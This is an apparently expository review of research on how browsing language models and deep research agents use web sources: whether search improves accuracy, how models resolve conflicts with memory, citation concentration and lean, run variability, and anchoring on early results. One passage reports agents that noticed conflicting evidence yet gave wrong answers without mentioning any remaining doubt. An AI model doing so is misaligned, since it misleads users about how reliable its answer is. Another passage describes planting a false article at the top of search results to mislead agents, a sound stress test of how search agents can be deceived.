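The case for browsing is mainly that it helps models get facts right. A language model learns by predicting text, so if people often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a model that predicts well will write it too. Nakano and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that the training objective rewards. More data and computing power would not remove them, since the model is doing what it was trained to do. Other errors, such as invented details, happen because the model falls short of its objective, and better training should reduce them.

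TruthfulQA tests models for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers learned from training text, using questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. In 2021, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both figures were higher than those of any version of GPT-3. The second figure is needed because a model can avoid falsehoods by not answering. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, and each of those replies counted as true. With another prompt, GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's answer was that you might cut yourself. WebGPT could also find the misconception on the web, as when it answered one question by stating that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

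Search was only one of several differences between WebGPT and GPT-3 in that test, and people scored WebGPT's answers while an automated measure scored GPT-3's. In a cleaner comparison from the same paper, the researchers trained GPT-3 to answer trivia questions with and without WebGPT's findings. Accuracy was 58.7% without the findings and 69.5% with them. On questions that did not overlap with the dataset's training questions or answers, it rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

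Base models have learned a lot since 2021, and the benefit of searching now looks smaller and less reliable. Ceron and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to score models' answers to factual questions from 0 to 1. With search on, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.890 to 0.896, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 0.867 to 0.916. A strong model can answer many of these questions from memory, which left little for search to correct. Search would presumably help much more with questions about last week's news.

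Searching can make answers worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which four models estimated quantities such as pay and health measurements, with up to five searches per question. Search increased the typical error of Claude Sonnet by 140% and of Gemini Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, was the only one that seemed to improve, possibly by chance. The test used only 25 questions from each dataset, but in both experiments the models that knew least gained most from search, as one would expect if search fills gaps in a model's memory and sometimes overwrites correct memories.

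### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Whether browsing corrects a model's belief depends on how the model responds to text that contradicts that belief. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to reconcile conflicting results from early experiments in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a passage with a swapped name looks wrong because its other details still fit the original name, whereas a well-written false passage doesn't look wrong.

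Jeripity Venkata then tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. When a question came with one sentence giving a different answer, Claude adopted that answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer first and then saw the sentence introduced as a new source that disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setting, all five models tended to adopt the new answer less often for better-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, adopted it for 84.6% of the most obscure items and 53.8% of the best-known ones.

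These figures probably overstate how readily a browsing model accepts what it reads. The "document" was a bare sentence in the user's message, with no website or author to judge, and a model could reasonably treat it as an instruction about what to assume. The results also depended heavily on the task, and models told to use their own knowledge followed the sentence in only 6 to 71% of cases.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a written version of a keynote lecture, reports that documents had the least influence on models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is unfortunate for browsing, because people most need to look up facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to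 a subject's Wikidata entry, but those questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change.

A real search usually returns several pages, and they may disagree. When passages conflicted, models preferred the one that matched their memory, according to Jeripity Venkata's summary of Xie and colleagues. A model that accepts a single page contradicting its memory may therefore reject that page when a second page supports its memory. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found that the language of the question also affects which of a multilingual model's memories become active, and so which of two competing passages the model picks.

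Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied beliefs that were wrong from the start. They took difficult research questions that four open models had each answered wrongly from memory, and put each model's wrong answer into the conversation as something it had already said. When the passages they then supplied contained the correct answer, three of the models each repeated their mistake in at most 3% of responses and answered correctly in at least 92%. The fourth, Nemotron, repeated its mistake in 27.5% and answered correctly in 57%, compared with 73% when the conversation did not mention the mistake.

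When the passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer, however, some models often declined to answer. Of the answers that the four models did give, 82% repeated the original mistake. A model whose search finds only loosely related pages may therefore repeat its old belief, this time with a list of sources.

Two of the models also ran their own searches in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Mentioning the wrong answer at the start raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell only from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so the repeated answer must mostly have replaced other failures. Finding and reading the evidence was the bigger problem. When the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, the models opened a decisive source in fewer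 than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage into the conversation raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. Except for Nemotron, these models seem to keep wrong beliefs mostly because they never read the page that would correct them.

Users who read only an agent's final answer may not learn that there was a conflict. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) followed agents, including Claude Code and a GPT-5 agent, through tasks where the model's memory contradicted the evidence or the correct answer. Signs of the conflict appeared most often in the first tenth of a run. Yet some of the more accurate agents noticed a conflict and still gave a wrong answer, without mentioning any remaining doubt.

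### Political lean before elections

A model's memory may also influence which parties and issues it mentions first. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited four search engines and two chatbots in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again before that year's US presidential election. Microsoft's Copilot could search the web, but ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, could not. The questions were neutral, such as "What are the best European Parliament parties?"

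The researchers measured each political family's share of mentions in the results and compared it with three benchmarks: opinion polls, the previous election's results and media coverage. They treated a share well above these benchmarks as bias. This definition doesn't require deciding what a perfectly neutral answer would be, but it ignores tone, so an article attacking a party counts the same as one praising it.

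In the European election, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would predict, but not more than the media did. One would expect this from a model that learned about politics largely from news. It also gave the Greens more attention than most of the benchmarks would justify, which news coverage doesn't explain. The chatbot results come from only 205 answers across two elections and several languages, and both chatbots refused some of the questions.

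For the American election, the researchers also recorded which issues came up. Of the issues in Google's results, 83% mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% with the economy left out. Bing's results were fairly balanced, and Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled Bing's. Copilot may have taken its issues from the pages it retrieved, in which case the same model connected to Google might have put different issues first. But ChatGPT's issues were also fairly balanced without any search, and the audit did not test Copilot with its web access turned off, so Copilot's balance could have come from either Bing or its own training.

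## Which web sources are found and cited

A browsing model can cite only the pages that its search returns, and it cites few of those. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, measured this narrowing by recording the data that ChatGPT's servers send to a user's browser. They submitted 80 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, 20 times each. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT made 1.45 searches per question on average, received about 23 pages and cited six or seven. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, it made nearly 12 searches and received about 74 pages, but cited only about eight. (The citation counts include supporting pages that readers may not see listed separately.)

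### From the web to a handful of citations

A model can find and cite a page only if the page is in the search engine's index, its stored copy of the web, and the model has permission to use it. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared the sources that ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave for 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times* and *Nature*, although each appeared in both other systems for at least 20 queries. All 21 block the crawler Google uses to collect material for Gemini. Google now lets site owners opt out of its AI search features as well, so AI Overviews may also lose some of these publishers.

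The company that runs the index may also favour its own sites. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini both cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often than ordinary Google Search did. The pattern is much stronger at Baidu, China's largest search engine. Li, Guan and colleagues submitted 500 questions to Baidu and Google in mid-2026 (*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, 2026). One site accounted for 27% of source listings in Baidu's Chinese overviews, compared with less than 7% for the top site in Google's Chinese overviews. Most of the leading sources in Baidu's overviews belonged to Baidu. The researchers searched from Milan, so people in China may see different results.

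Search engines rank pages partly by the links that other sites give them, which helps sites that are already well known. AI search seems to inherit some of this bias. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems, Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. When an AI system and an ordinary search engine returned the same site, it was most often the search engine's top result. But 37% of all the sites in the study appeared only in AI answers, and 38% appeared in both kinds of search.

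Rankings also depend on the query, which the model writes. For questions asked in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about two-thirds of the runs that Jiang and colleagues could observe. The older GPT-5.2 Instant almost always searched in both languages. A parent in Chengdu who asks in Chinese about homework may therefore get an answer based on research about American or British schools. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) summarises two related studies. Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai found that Microsoft's Copilot relied mostly on British and American outlets before Taiwan's 2024 election, whichever language the researchers used. Li and Sinnamon audited more than 1,000 answers to questions of public interest and found that American commercial and news sites dominated, while academic and government sources were scarce.

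Finally, the model chooses which results to use. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, about 17% of the pages that ChatGPT cited had come with an excerpt of at least 500 characters, compared with less than 2% of the pages it didn't cite. Longer excerpts may give the model more information, although the study can't show that length led to the citations. GPT-5.4 Thinking also chose some sources before it saw the results, by restricting searches to a particular website. It did this in 25% of its queries in the first round of searching and 55% in later rounds. Searching this way can bypass the ranking, but the model is likely to pick sites it encountered in training or in earlier results.

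### Popular sites and concentrated citations

Some audits of the final citations find that a few outlets receive a large share of them, while others find that AI search cites less popular sites than ordinary search does. These findings can both be true, because citations can be concentrated on sites that few people visit. For example, a model that took every answer about schools from one teacher's little-read blog would concentrate all its citations for that topic on an unpopular site.

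A common measure of concentration is the Gini index. For $U$ sites, where site $i$ receives $x_i$ citations and the average is $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{1}{2U^2\bar{x}} \sum_{i=1}^{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} |x_i - x_j|$$

The Gini index is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations, and it approaches 1 when one site among many receives nearly all of them. Four sites with 7, 1, 1 and 1 citations have an index of 0.45.

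Yang used this measure on about 366,000 citations from a public website where people compared AI search systems between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. The Gini index for news citations was 0.83 for OpenAI's models, 0.77 for Perplexity's and 0.69 for Google's. Twenty outlets received 67% of OpenAI's news citations, and Reuters alone received 23%. Perplexity's top twenty received a smaller share than Google's (28.5% against 31.9%), but its index was higher because it also cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which looked for AI-written pages among the citations of four systems, also found that ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated.

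Those figures show that AI citations are unequal, but not whether they are more unequal than ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found that all six AI systems had a lower Gini index than both Google and Bing, meaning that the AI systems spread their citations a little more evenly. The difference was statistically clear against both search engines only for Gemini and Grok.

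The audits measured a website's popularity by its rank in Tranco, a public list in which the most popular site is number 1. The table shows the median rank of the sites each system returned in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Type | Median popularity rank |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AI search | 713 |
| Google | Ordinary search | 746 |
| Perplexity | AI search | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | AI search | 1,809 |
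| Bing | Ordinary search | 2,412 |
| Grok | AI search | 2,507 |
| Gemini | AI search | 3,805 |
| Copilot | AI search | 3,912 |

Five of the six AI systems cited less popular sites than Google did, but only three cited less popular sites than Bing did. Less popular sites are not necessarily obscure, since a site at number 3,912 is in the top 0.4% of the million websites that Tranco ranks.

Grossman and colleagues also found that AI search favoured less popular sites, but the size of the difference depended on which sources they counted. Among all the sources listed, the share from the 1,000 most popular sites was 38% for Google Search, 37% for AI Overviews and 28% for Gemini. Among the first sources listed, the shares were 53%, 40% and 33%. Blocking by big publishers must account for some of Gemini's gap, but a gap remained when the researchers adjusted for it.

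Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between companies. ChatGPT cited popular sites and concentrated its news citations on a few agencies, while Gemini cited less popular sites and spread its citations more widely. Companies also differ in the types of source they cite. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. GPT-4o-mini with web search took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and 0.1% from social media and forums. For Google's AI Overviews, the shares were about 10% and 8.5%. On a question about homework, GPT-4o-mini may cite an encyclopedia's summary of the research, while AI Overviews may cite a forum where parents argue about it.

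### Credibility and political lean

A site's popularity doesn't establish its reliability, so credibility has to be measured separately. Most audits use ratings of whole websites, particularly those from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political lean. Yang used scores that Lin and colleagues (2023) had compiled from several such ratings, and classed 96% of OpenAI's rated news citations as high-quality, compared with roughly 90% for both Google and Perplexity.

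Zhang and colleagues found that AI search did not generally return more credible sources than ordinary search, and Gemini scored lowest. Gemini's position depends heavily on the rating of Wikipedia, which made up 41% of its rated citations and scored slightly below the midpoint of their scale. Bing scored highest partly because 28% of its rated citations went to bing.com, which has a good rating. A reader who trusts Wikipedia more than Media Bias/Fact Check does would rank the systems differently.

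Grossman and colleagues asked Google and Gemini what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Among sources with a credibility rating, 10.6% of those in Google Search came from sites of medium or low credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini. The gap for AI Overviews is small, and only about half of the sources had a rating. Gemini also relied more than ordinary search on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and cited the government's own site, congress.gov, less often.

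Yang found that right-leaning outlets received only 0.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 0.8% of Google's and 1.2% of Perplexity's, while left-leaning outlets received 14.5%, 26.3% and 23.6%. The rest went to centrist outlets. Yang classified outlets by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Zhang and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings instead and found that all eight systems leaned left on average, including the search engines Google and Bing. The lean of AI citations may therefore come largely from the search results or the supply of news online, possibly with no contribution from the base model.

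Both measures describe whole outlets, and an outlet's political lean is a poor guide to any single article. A newspaper with mostly left-wing readers can publish a neutral report on a homework trial. Also, most of the questions in Yang's data were not about politics.

### How much of a source reaches the answer

A citation next to a sentence doesn't guarantee that the page supports it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), cited by Huang and colleagues, audited four AI search systems and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. Systems have changed a great deal since then, but the problem has not disappeared. In December 2025, an AI Overview declared Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua that had not yet taken place. Grossman and colleagues found that only one of its sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won, so the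 other links made the answer look better supported than it was.

Huang and colleagues split 1,100 answers from each system into individual statements and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported each statement. On average, a cited page supported about half of the statements in an answer from GPT-4o-mini and 45% of those in an AI Overview. One page may support statements that another doesn't, so these figures are not error rates. In AI Overviews, pages from forums and social media supported 22 percentage points less of the answer than the average source cited alongside them, and Wikipedia supported 5 points more. An Overview about homework that cites both a Reddit thread and a Wikipedia article may therefore contain little from the thread.

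The method scored each page by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages that could match. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, most of the apparent disadvantage of short pages disappeared. Some of the gap for forums could have the same cause, since forum posts are often short.

An answer can also repeat what a source says without showing what kind of evidence it is. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that writes answers from Reddit discussions. First-person singular words, such as "I" and "my", made up 3.3% of the words in the comments it quoted and 0.06% of the words in the answers it wrote from them. For example, "I stopped making my son do homework and he was happier" may become advice to reduce homework, which sounds as though it is based on more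 than one family's experience.

Readers could find these gaps by opening the sources, but few do. Huang and colleagues report that in the Pew study of Google searches, people clicked a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

### Why a single run misleads

The same question can bring different sources a few minutes later. Researchers usually measure this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two answers share by the number of different sources in both together:

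$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two answers with six sources each, three of them shared, have a Jaccard index of 3/9, or 0.33.

Jiang and colleagues measured an average overlap of 0.29 between the pages that ChatGPT, using GPT-5.5 Instant, retrieved in two runs of the same question. Over 20 runs, it retrieved 132 different pages per question. About 45% of these pages appeared in only one run, and 8% appeared in at least 14. The overlap was higher for websites, at 0.40. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports similar overlaps for the websites that systems cited: about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

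Ordinary search results also vary, but less than those of AI search. When Grossman and colleagues repeated 100 queries, the overlap between runs was 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", altered the sources in AI Overviews considerably more than repeating the query did.

Deep research agents may vary most of all. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compared ten reports that one agent wrote from an identical prompt, and the median overlap between the pages they cited was just over 0.01. This variation makes it harder to tell whether a question's wording slants the search. For example, if the two bottled-water reports in DeepTRACE cited entirely different pages, that would be weak evidence that the wording mattered, because two reports from the same wording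 might have done so too.

Much of the variation between runs seems to come from retrieval. Goyal and colleagues asked Reddit Answers 10,000 questions, three times each. For questions from large communities, about 90% of the answers were nearly identical when two runs retrieved the same posts. When the posts differed, nearly identical answers were extremely rare.

On the open web, differences in sources explain less of the variation between answers. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, all to prompts that ask for a list. Two answers to the same prompt from the same system had different first items 32% of the time. When two ChatGPT answers used the same search query, their average similarity was 0.82 if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones, on a scale where 1 means identical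 lists. The researchers could not see everything that ChatGPT retrieved, so unseen differences in the pages may explain some of the remaining variation. The writing stage probably adds variation too. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), when a system wrote a second version of an answer, it made the same choice about whether to cite a given page 85% of the time.

Repeating a question helps, but the number of runs needed depends on how close the top items are. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs, in line with the advice in *Don't Measure Once* (2026), almost always identified the item that a system most often put first when it had a clear lead, but did so only about half the time when two items were close. Even perfectly consistent answers can mislead, because repeating a question doesn't reveal what a system always leaves out. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka,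 ChatGPT and Gemini named the buffalo race Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it.

Random variation is a serious problem when the evidence is a screenshot of a single biased answer. It matters less for averages over thousands of queries, such as those in the audits of popularity and lean, because most of it cancels out.

### Popular sources and popular beliefs

WebGPT's developers worried that browsing models would entrench prevailing beliefs. Audits of source popularity don't test this, because a source can be more or less popular than the views it publishes. For example, the BBC might report a trial in which homework didn't help seven-year-olds, a finding many parents would reject, while a parenting blog with 50 readers might repeat the common opinion that homework builds character. A model that switched from the BBC to the blog would be citing a less popular source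 for a more popular belief.

A wider range of sources also doesn't guarantee a wider range of views. Li and colleagues found that only 103 of the 3,183 websites appearing in Baidu's or Google's Chinese overviews appeared in both. Yet on the 331 questions they could compare, the two systems' answers had a median similarity in meaning of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. Most of these questions were factual, so good sources should agree on them. The measure also can't reliably detect disagreement, because two texts with opposite conclusions about homework can score as similar simply for being about homework.

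The audit of Reddit Answers comes closest to measuring the popularity of a view, because Reddit users vote on individual comments. Goyal and colleagues compared the comments that the system used with others from the same threads. The median comment it used scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it did not use. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.5% of those it used. High scores still predicted selection after the researchers controlled for a comment's length, age and position in the thread.

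The preference for high-scoring comments may mean that the system passes on the majority's opinion and filters out dissent. But people also upvote comments for being helpful or funny, and they downvote rudeness and bad advice. The researchers could not directly measure how well each comment answered the question, so some of the preference for high scores may be a preference for good answers. The result may not apply to other browsing models. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered a sample of the same questions with web search available, only 18 of their 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit.

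A proper test would compare the views on the retrieved pages with the view in the answer. Grossman and colleagues collected suitable material but did not make this comparison. A third of the AI Overviews on their 1,000 debate questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 6% of Gemini's answers. Researchers could record which side each retrieved page took, use opinion polls to find out which side most people take, and then check whether the yes-or-no answers followed the evidence, most of the pages or most of the public.

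## How early findings steer the rest of the search

A deep research agent bases its queries on what it has already read, so a chance find at the start can influence what it searches for next, which pages it opens and when it stops. An agent whose first article on homework is about anxiety may search for more on anxiety, find three pages that agree, and stop searching. Every citation in its report can then be correct even though the evidence as a whole is one-sided.

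Researchers can detect this only if they know what the agent could have read as well as what it did read. Nobody knows everything an agent could have read on the open web, so most of the experiments below use closed collections of documents.

### Comparing what an agent read with what it could have read

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, treat a search as a sample from a fixed candidate pool. Each of the pool's $N$ documents has a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1, which records which side of a claim it supports and how strongly. The yardstick is the average over the whole pool:

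$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

The researchers compare this with the "Opened Mean", the average score of only the documents that the agent read.

Suppose an agent is checking the claim that homework helps young pupils, using a pool of ten documents. Four support the claim (+1 each) and six oppose it (−1 each), so the pool's average is −0.2, a slight lean against the claim. If the agent reads three of the supporting documents and then stops, its Opened Mean (the average score of the documents it opened) is +1. This is worse than amplifying the pool's lean, because the agent's evidence now supports the claim.

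If we know how likely the agent was to pick each document, we can correct for this, much as pollsters give extra weight to groups they have trouble reaching. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance in each round of picking one of the four supporting documents and a 20% chance of picking one of the six opposing ones. Each supporting document then has a 20% chance of being picked, twice the 10% it would have in a random draw, so it should count half (+0.5). Each opposing document has a chance of about 3.3%, a third of the random 10%, so it should count triple (−3). Over many rounds the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, the same as the pool's average.

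The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single short search. With these odds, about half of all searches that pick three documents find only supporting ones. Their corrected score is +0.5, which is still on the wrong side. If one of the three documents opposes the claim, the corrected score is about −0.7.

Xiao and colleagues therefore combine it with a prediction. Before the search starts, a statistical model predicts a score $m_i$ for every document in the pool, and the documents that the agent reads then correct the average prediction $\bar{m}$:

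$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t} - m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $J_t$ is the document the agent picked in round $t$, $p_t$ is the chance that document had of being picked, and $s_t$ is the chance that the search lasted until round $t$. The search ran for $T$ rounds out of a possible $K$. If only half of such searches reach a third round, the third document counts double to make up for the searches that stopped earlier. Because the result is erratic for short searches, the researchers then move it roughly halfway back toward $\bar{m}$. If some documents had no chance of being read, the method gives a range instead of a single number. The range would be 0.6 wide if this were true of three of the ten homework documents.

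The researchers tested this on 200 questions from medical reviews, covering 3,169 studies in total. A study's score depended on whether it reported an increase or a decrease in the outcome. Two fairly small open models searched for four rounds per question. On average, the Opened Mean missed the pool's average by 0.174 and the corrected estimate by 0.158, which is 9.2% less. The researchers also reordered the same studies so that either the supporting or the opposing ones came first. This changed the Opened Mean by 0.245 and the corrected estimate by 0.148, which is 39.4% less. Some of that change would have appeared without reordering, because the choice of studies was partly random. On a separate set of 200 review questions, the change in the Opened Mean was only about 0.04.

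The results look much stronger for Open Deep Research, a public agent that the researchers tested on 36 debatable claims, but most of the improvement came from having a good prediction and little from the weighting. The researchers kept the agent's planning and writing but replaced its web search with a fixed set of documents. After the agent had picked two documents, the correction reduced the average error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the sensitivity to document order by 87.2%. The prediction alone, which ignores everything the agent read, had an error of 0.240. In another test on the same kind of claims, with up to ten rounds of searching, a simpler method that moved the Opened Mean three-quarters of the way toward the average for other questions had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for the correction.

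The test of the public agent is better evidence for the loop. Each pair of runs began with the same query and differed only in the order of the documents. The researchers also used the same random draws in both runs and reused the model's response whenever its input was identical, so chance could not cause the differences between runs. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had picked different sequences of documents. Early evidence clearly changed later searches. A self-reinforcing loop would also require the new queries to be more one-sided than the old ones, and the paper does not report whether they were.

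### Why a better estimate doesn't measure the search's effect

Corrected estimates can't be used to work out how much a search distorted the evidence. Suppose two agents have the same ten documents about homework. One sees the supporting documents first and reads three of them, while the other does the same with the opposing documents. Their Opened Means are +1 and −1, so the order made a difference of 2. A good correction moves both estimates toward −0.2 and shrinks the difference between them toward zero, so using the corrected difference to measure the effect of the order would wrongly suggest that there was none.

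Xiao and colleagues prove the general version. A search policy is a rule for choosing documents and deciding when to stop. If an estimate $\tilde{\theta}$ equals the pool's average in expectation under every policy, then for any two policies $g$ and $g'$

$$E[\tilde{\theta}(g) - \tilde{\theta}(g')] = \theta^* - \theta^* = 0$$

Measuring a policy's effect directly requires changing the policy and comparing what the agent reads. The researchers did this in 4,800 runs on medical questions. The agent chose the documents in half of the runs, and they were picked at random in the other half. Within each half, the agent decided when to stop in some runs, and the search always ran for ten rounds in the rest.

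The effect of letting the agent choose was moderately consistent when the researchers repeated the runs, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of letting it stop had a reliability of only 0.10, so these runs give little reason to think that the agents' stopping decisions pushed the evidence on a given question in a particular direction. As the theorem implies, differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effect of selection (0.24 and 0.27).

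Auditors can use the correction to check whether a report reflects the available evidence, provided that the system records how likely it was to pick each document. To find out whether the search is at fault, they have to rerun it under different conditions. Both checks need a fixed pool of documents, and the pool's average is only a convention, because it counts a large trial and a weak one equally unless someone assigns weights in advance.

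### The order of the first results

In a separate study, Xiao and Yu followed individual searches step by step to find out at what stage a bad start harms them. They built 1,000 small worlds of fictional people, events and organisations, so that models could not answer from memory. Each world had 19 to 29 documents, most of them a sentence or two long. Ten models could search a world by keyword, getting up to three results each time, and could open documents to read them in full.

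One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always contained one document naming the right person, one naming a wrong person and one irrelevant document. The two versions of the test differed only in the order of the two relevant documents. Putting the wrong one first made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, and was 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that it is unclear whether the change in order raised or lowered its rate of wrong answers.

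When the researchers instead gave the models all the relevant documents at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This suggests that order matters more when a model has to search, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty. In the search task, a model could make only three calls, counting both searches and document openings. A model that searched once and opened both relevant documents had used all three calls and had one document supporting each answer. The correct answer was the one supported by three of the five relevant documents in the collection. That majority was evident from all five documents but not from the two the model had opened.

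Some models often declined to choose, which is a sensible response to a tie. GLM-5 declined in 89% of runs, which helps to explain its small effect, while Opus 5 declined in 3%. The effects also depended on details of the set-up. The increase for Opus 5 was 7 points in one earlier version of the experiment and 36 points in another.

Records of the documents each model opened suggest that the models erred for different reasons when the wrong document came first. Opus 5 erred mostly because it didn't read the second document. It opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol usually read the second document but often still sided with the first. It opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 runs and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

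Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, ran a similar test in a larger invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. They added one false but plausible article at the top of the first results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search without limit and the rest of the collection contained the truth. It hardly searched more, averaging 6.6 calls instead of 6.5. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Unlike Xiao and Yu, Shah and Ozgur added a new document, and they tested it only in the top position, so the fall can't be attributed to order alone.

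There is some evidence of the same tendency in commercial products. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the visible steps of six deep research systems, including Google's and OpenAI's, on 100 questions that had caused other agents trouble. The systems used much more of what they retrieved early than of what they retrieved late, and they tended to neglect important late material even when it was more relevant. The researchers call this an "anchor effect". It may be harmless, since an agent that has already found what it needs has less use for later pages. However, some mistakes led to further mistakes, and for Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these occurred in the first third of the run.

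Zhan and colleagues also found that the systems favoured information repeated across passages. Among highly relevant material, the systems ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. If ten pages describe homework as character-building and two equally relevant pages describe a trial that found no benefit, the systems would be more likely to overlook the trial. This fits WebGPT's warning about entrenching existing beliefs, but the measure exaggerates the pattern because it counted a group as used if the system used any passage in it, and large groups have more passages to use.

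### A wrong hypothesis before the search

People often tell a model what they think the answer is. Xiao and Yu tested whether a user's belief slants the search itself, which most experiments on question wording can't show. The user asked a question, such as who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables, then added a wrong name, said they weren't sure of it, and asked the model to check. Each fictional world had three early first-hand records naming the right author and three later documents naming the wrong one. The model could make eight calls.

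A model can fail this test by never retrieving a document that contradicts the user, by retrieving one without opening it, or by opening one and still giving the wrong answer. The table shows how much the wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy, and how much less often the models retrieved and opened a contradicting document. The last two columns show how accuracy changed when the researchers added one of two instructions. All figures are in percentage points. Fable 5 is missing because of its empty responses.

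| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in retrieving | Drop in opening | With "search for evidence against" | With "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
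| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | none detected | none detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | none detected | none detected | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | none detected | none detected | not tested | not tested |

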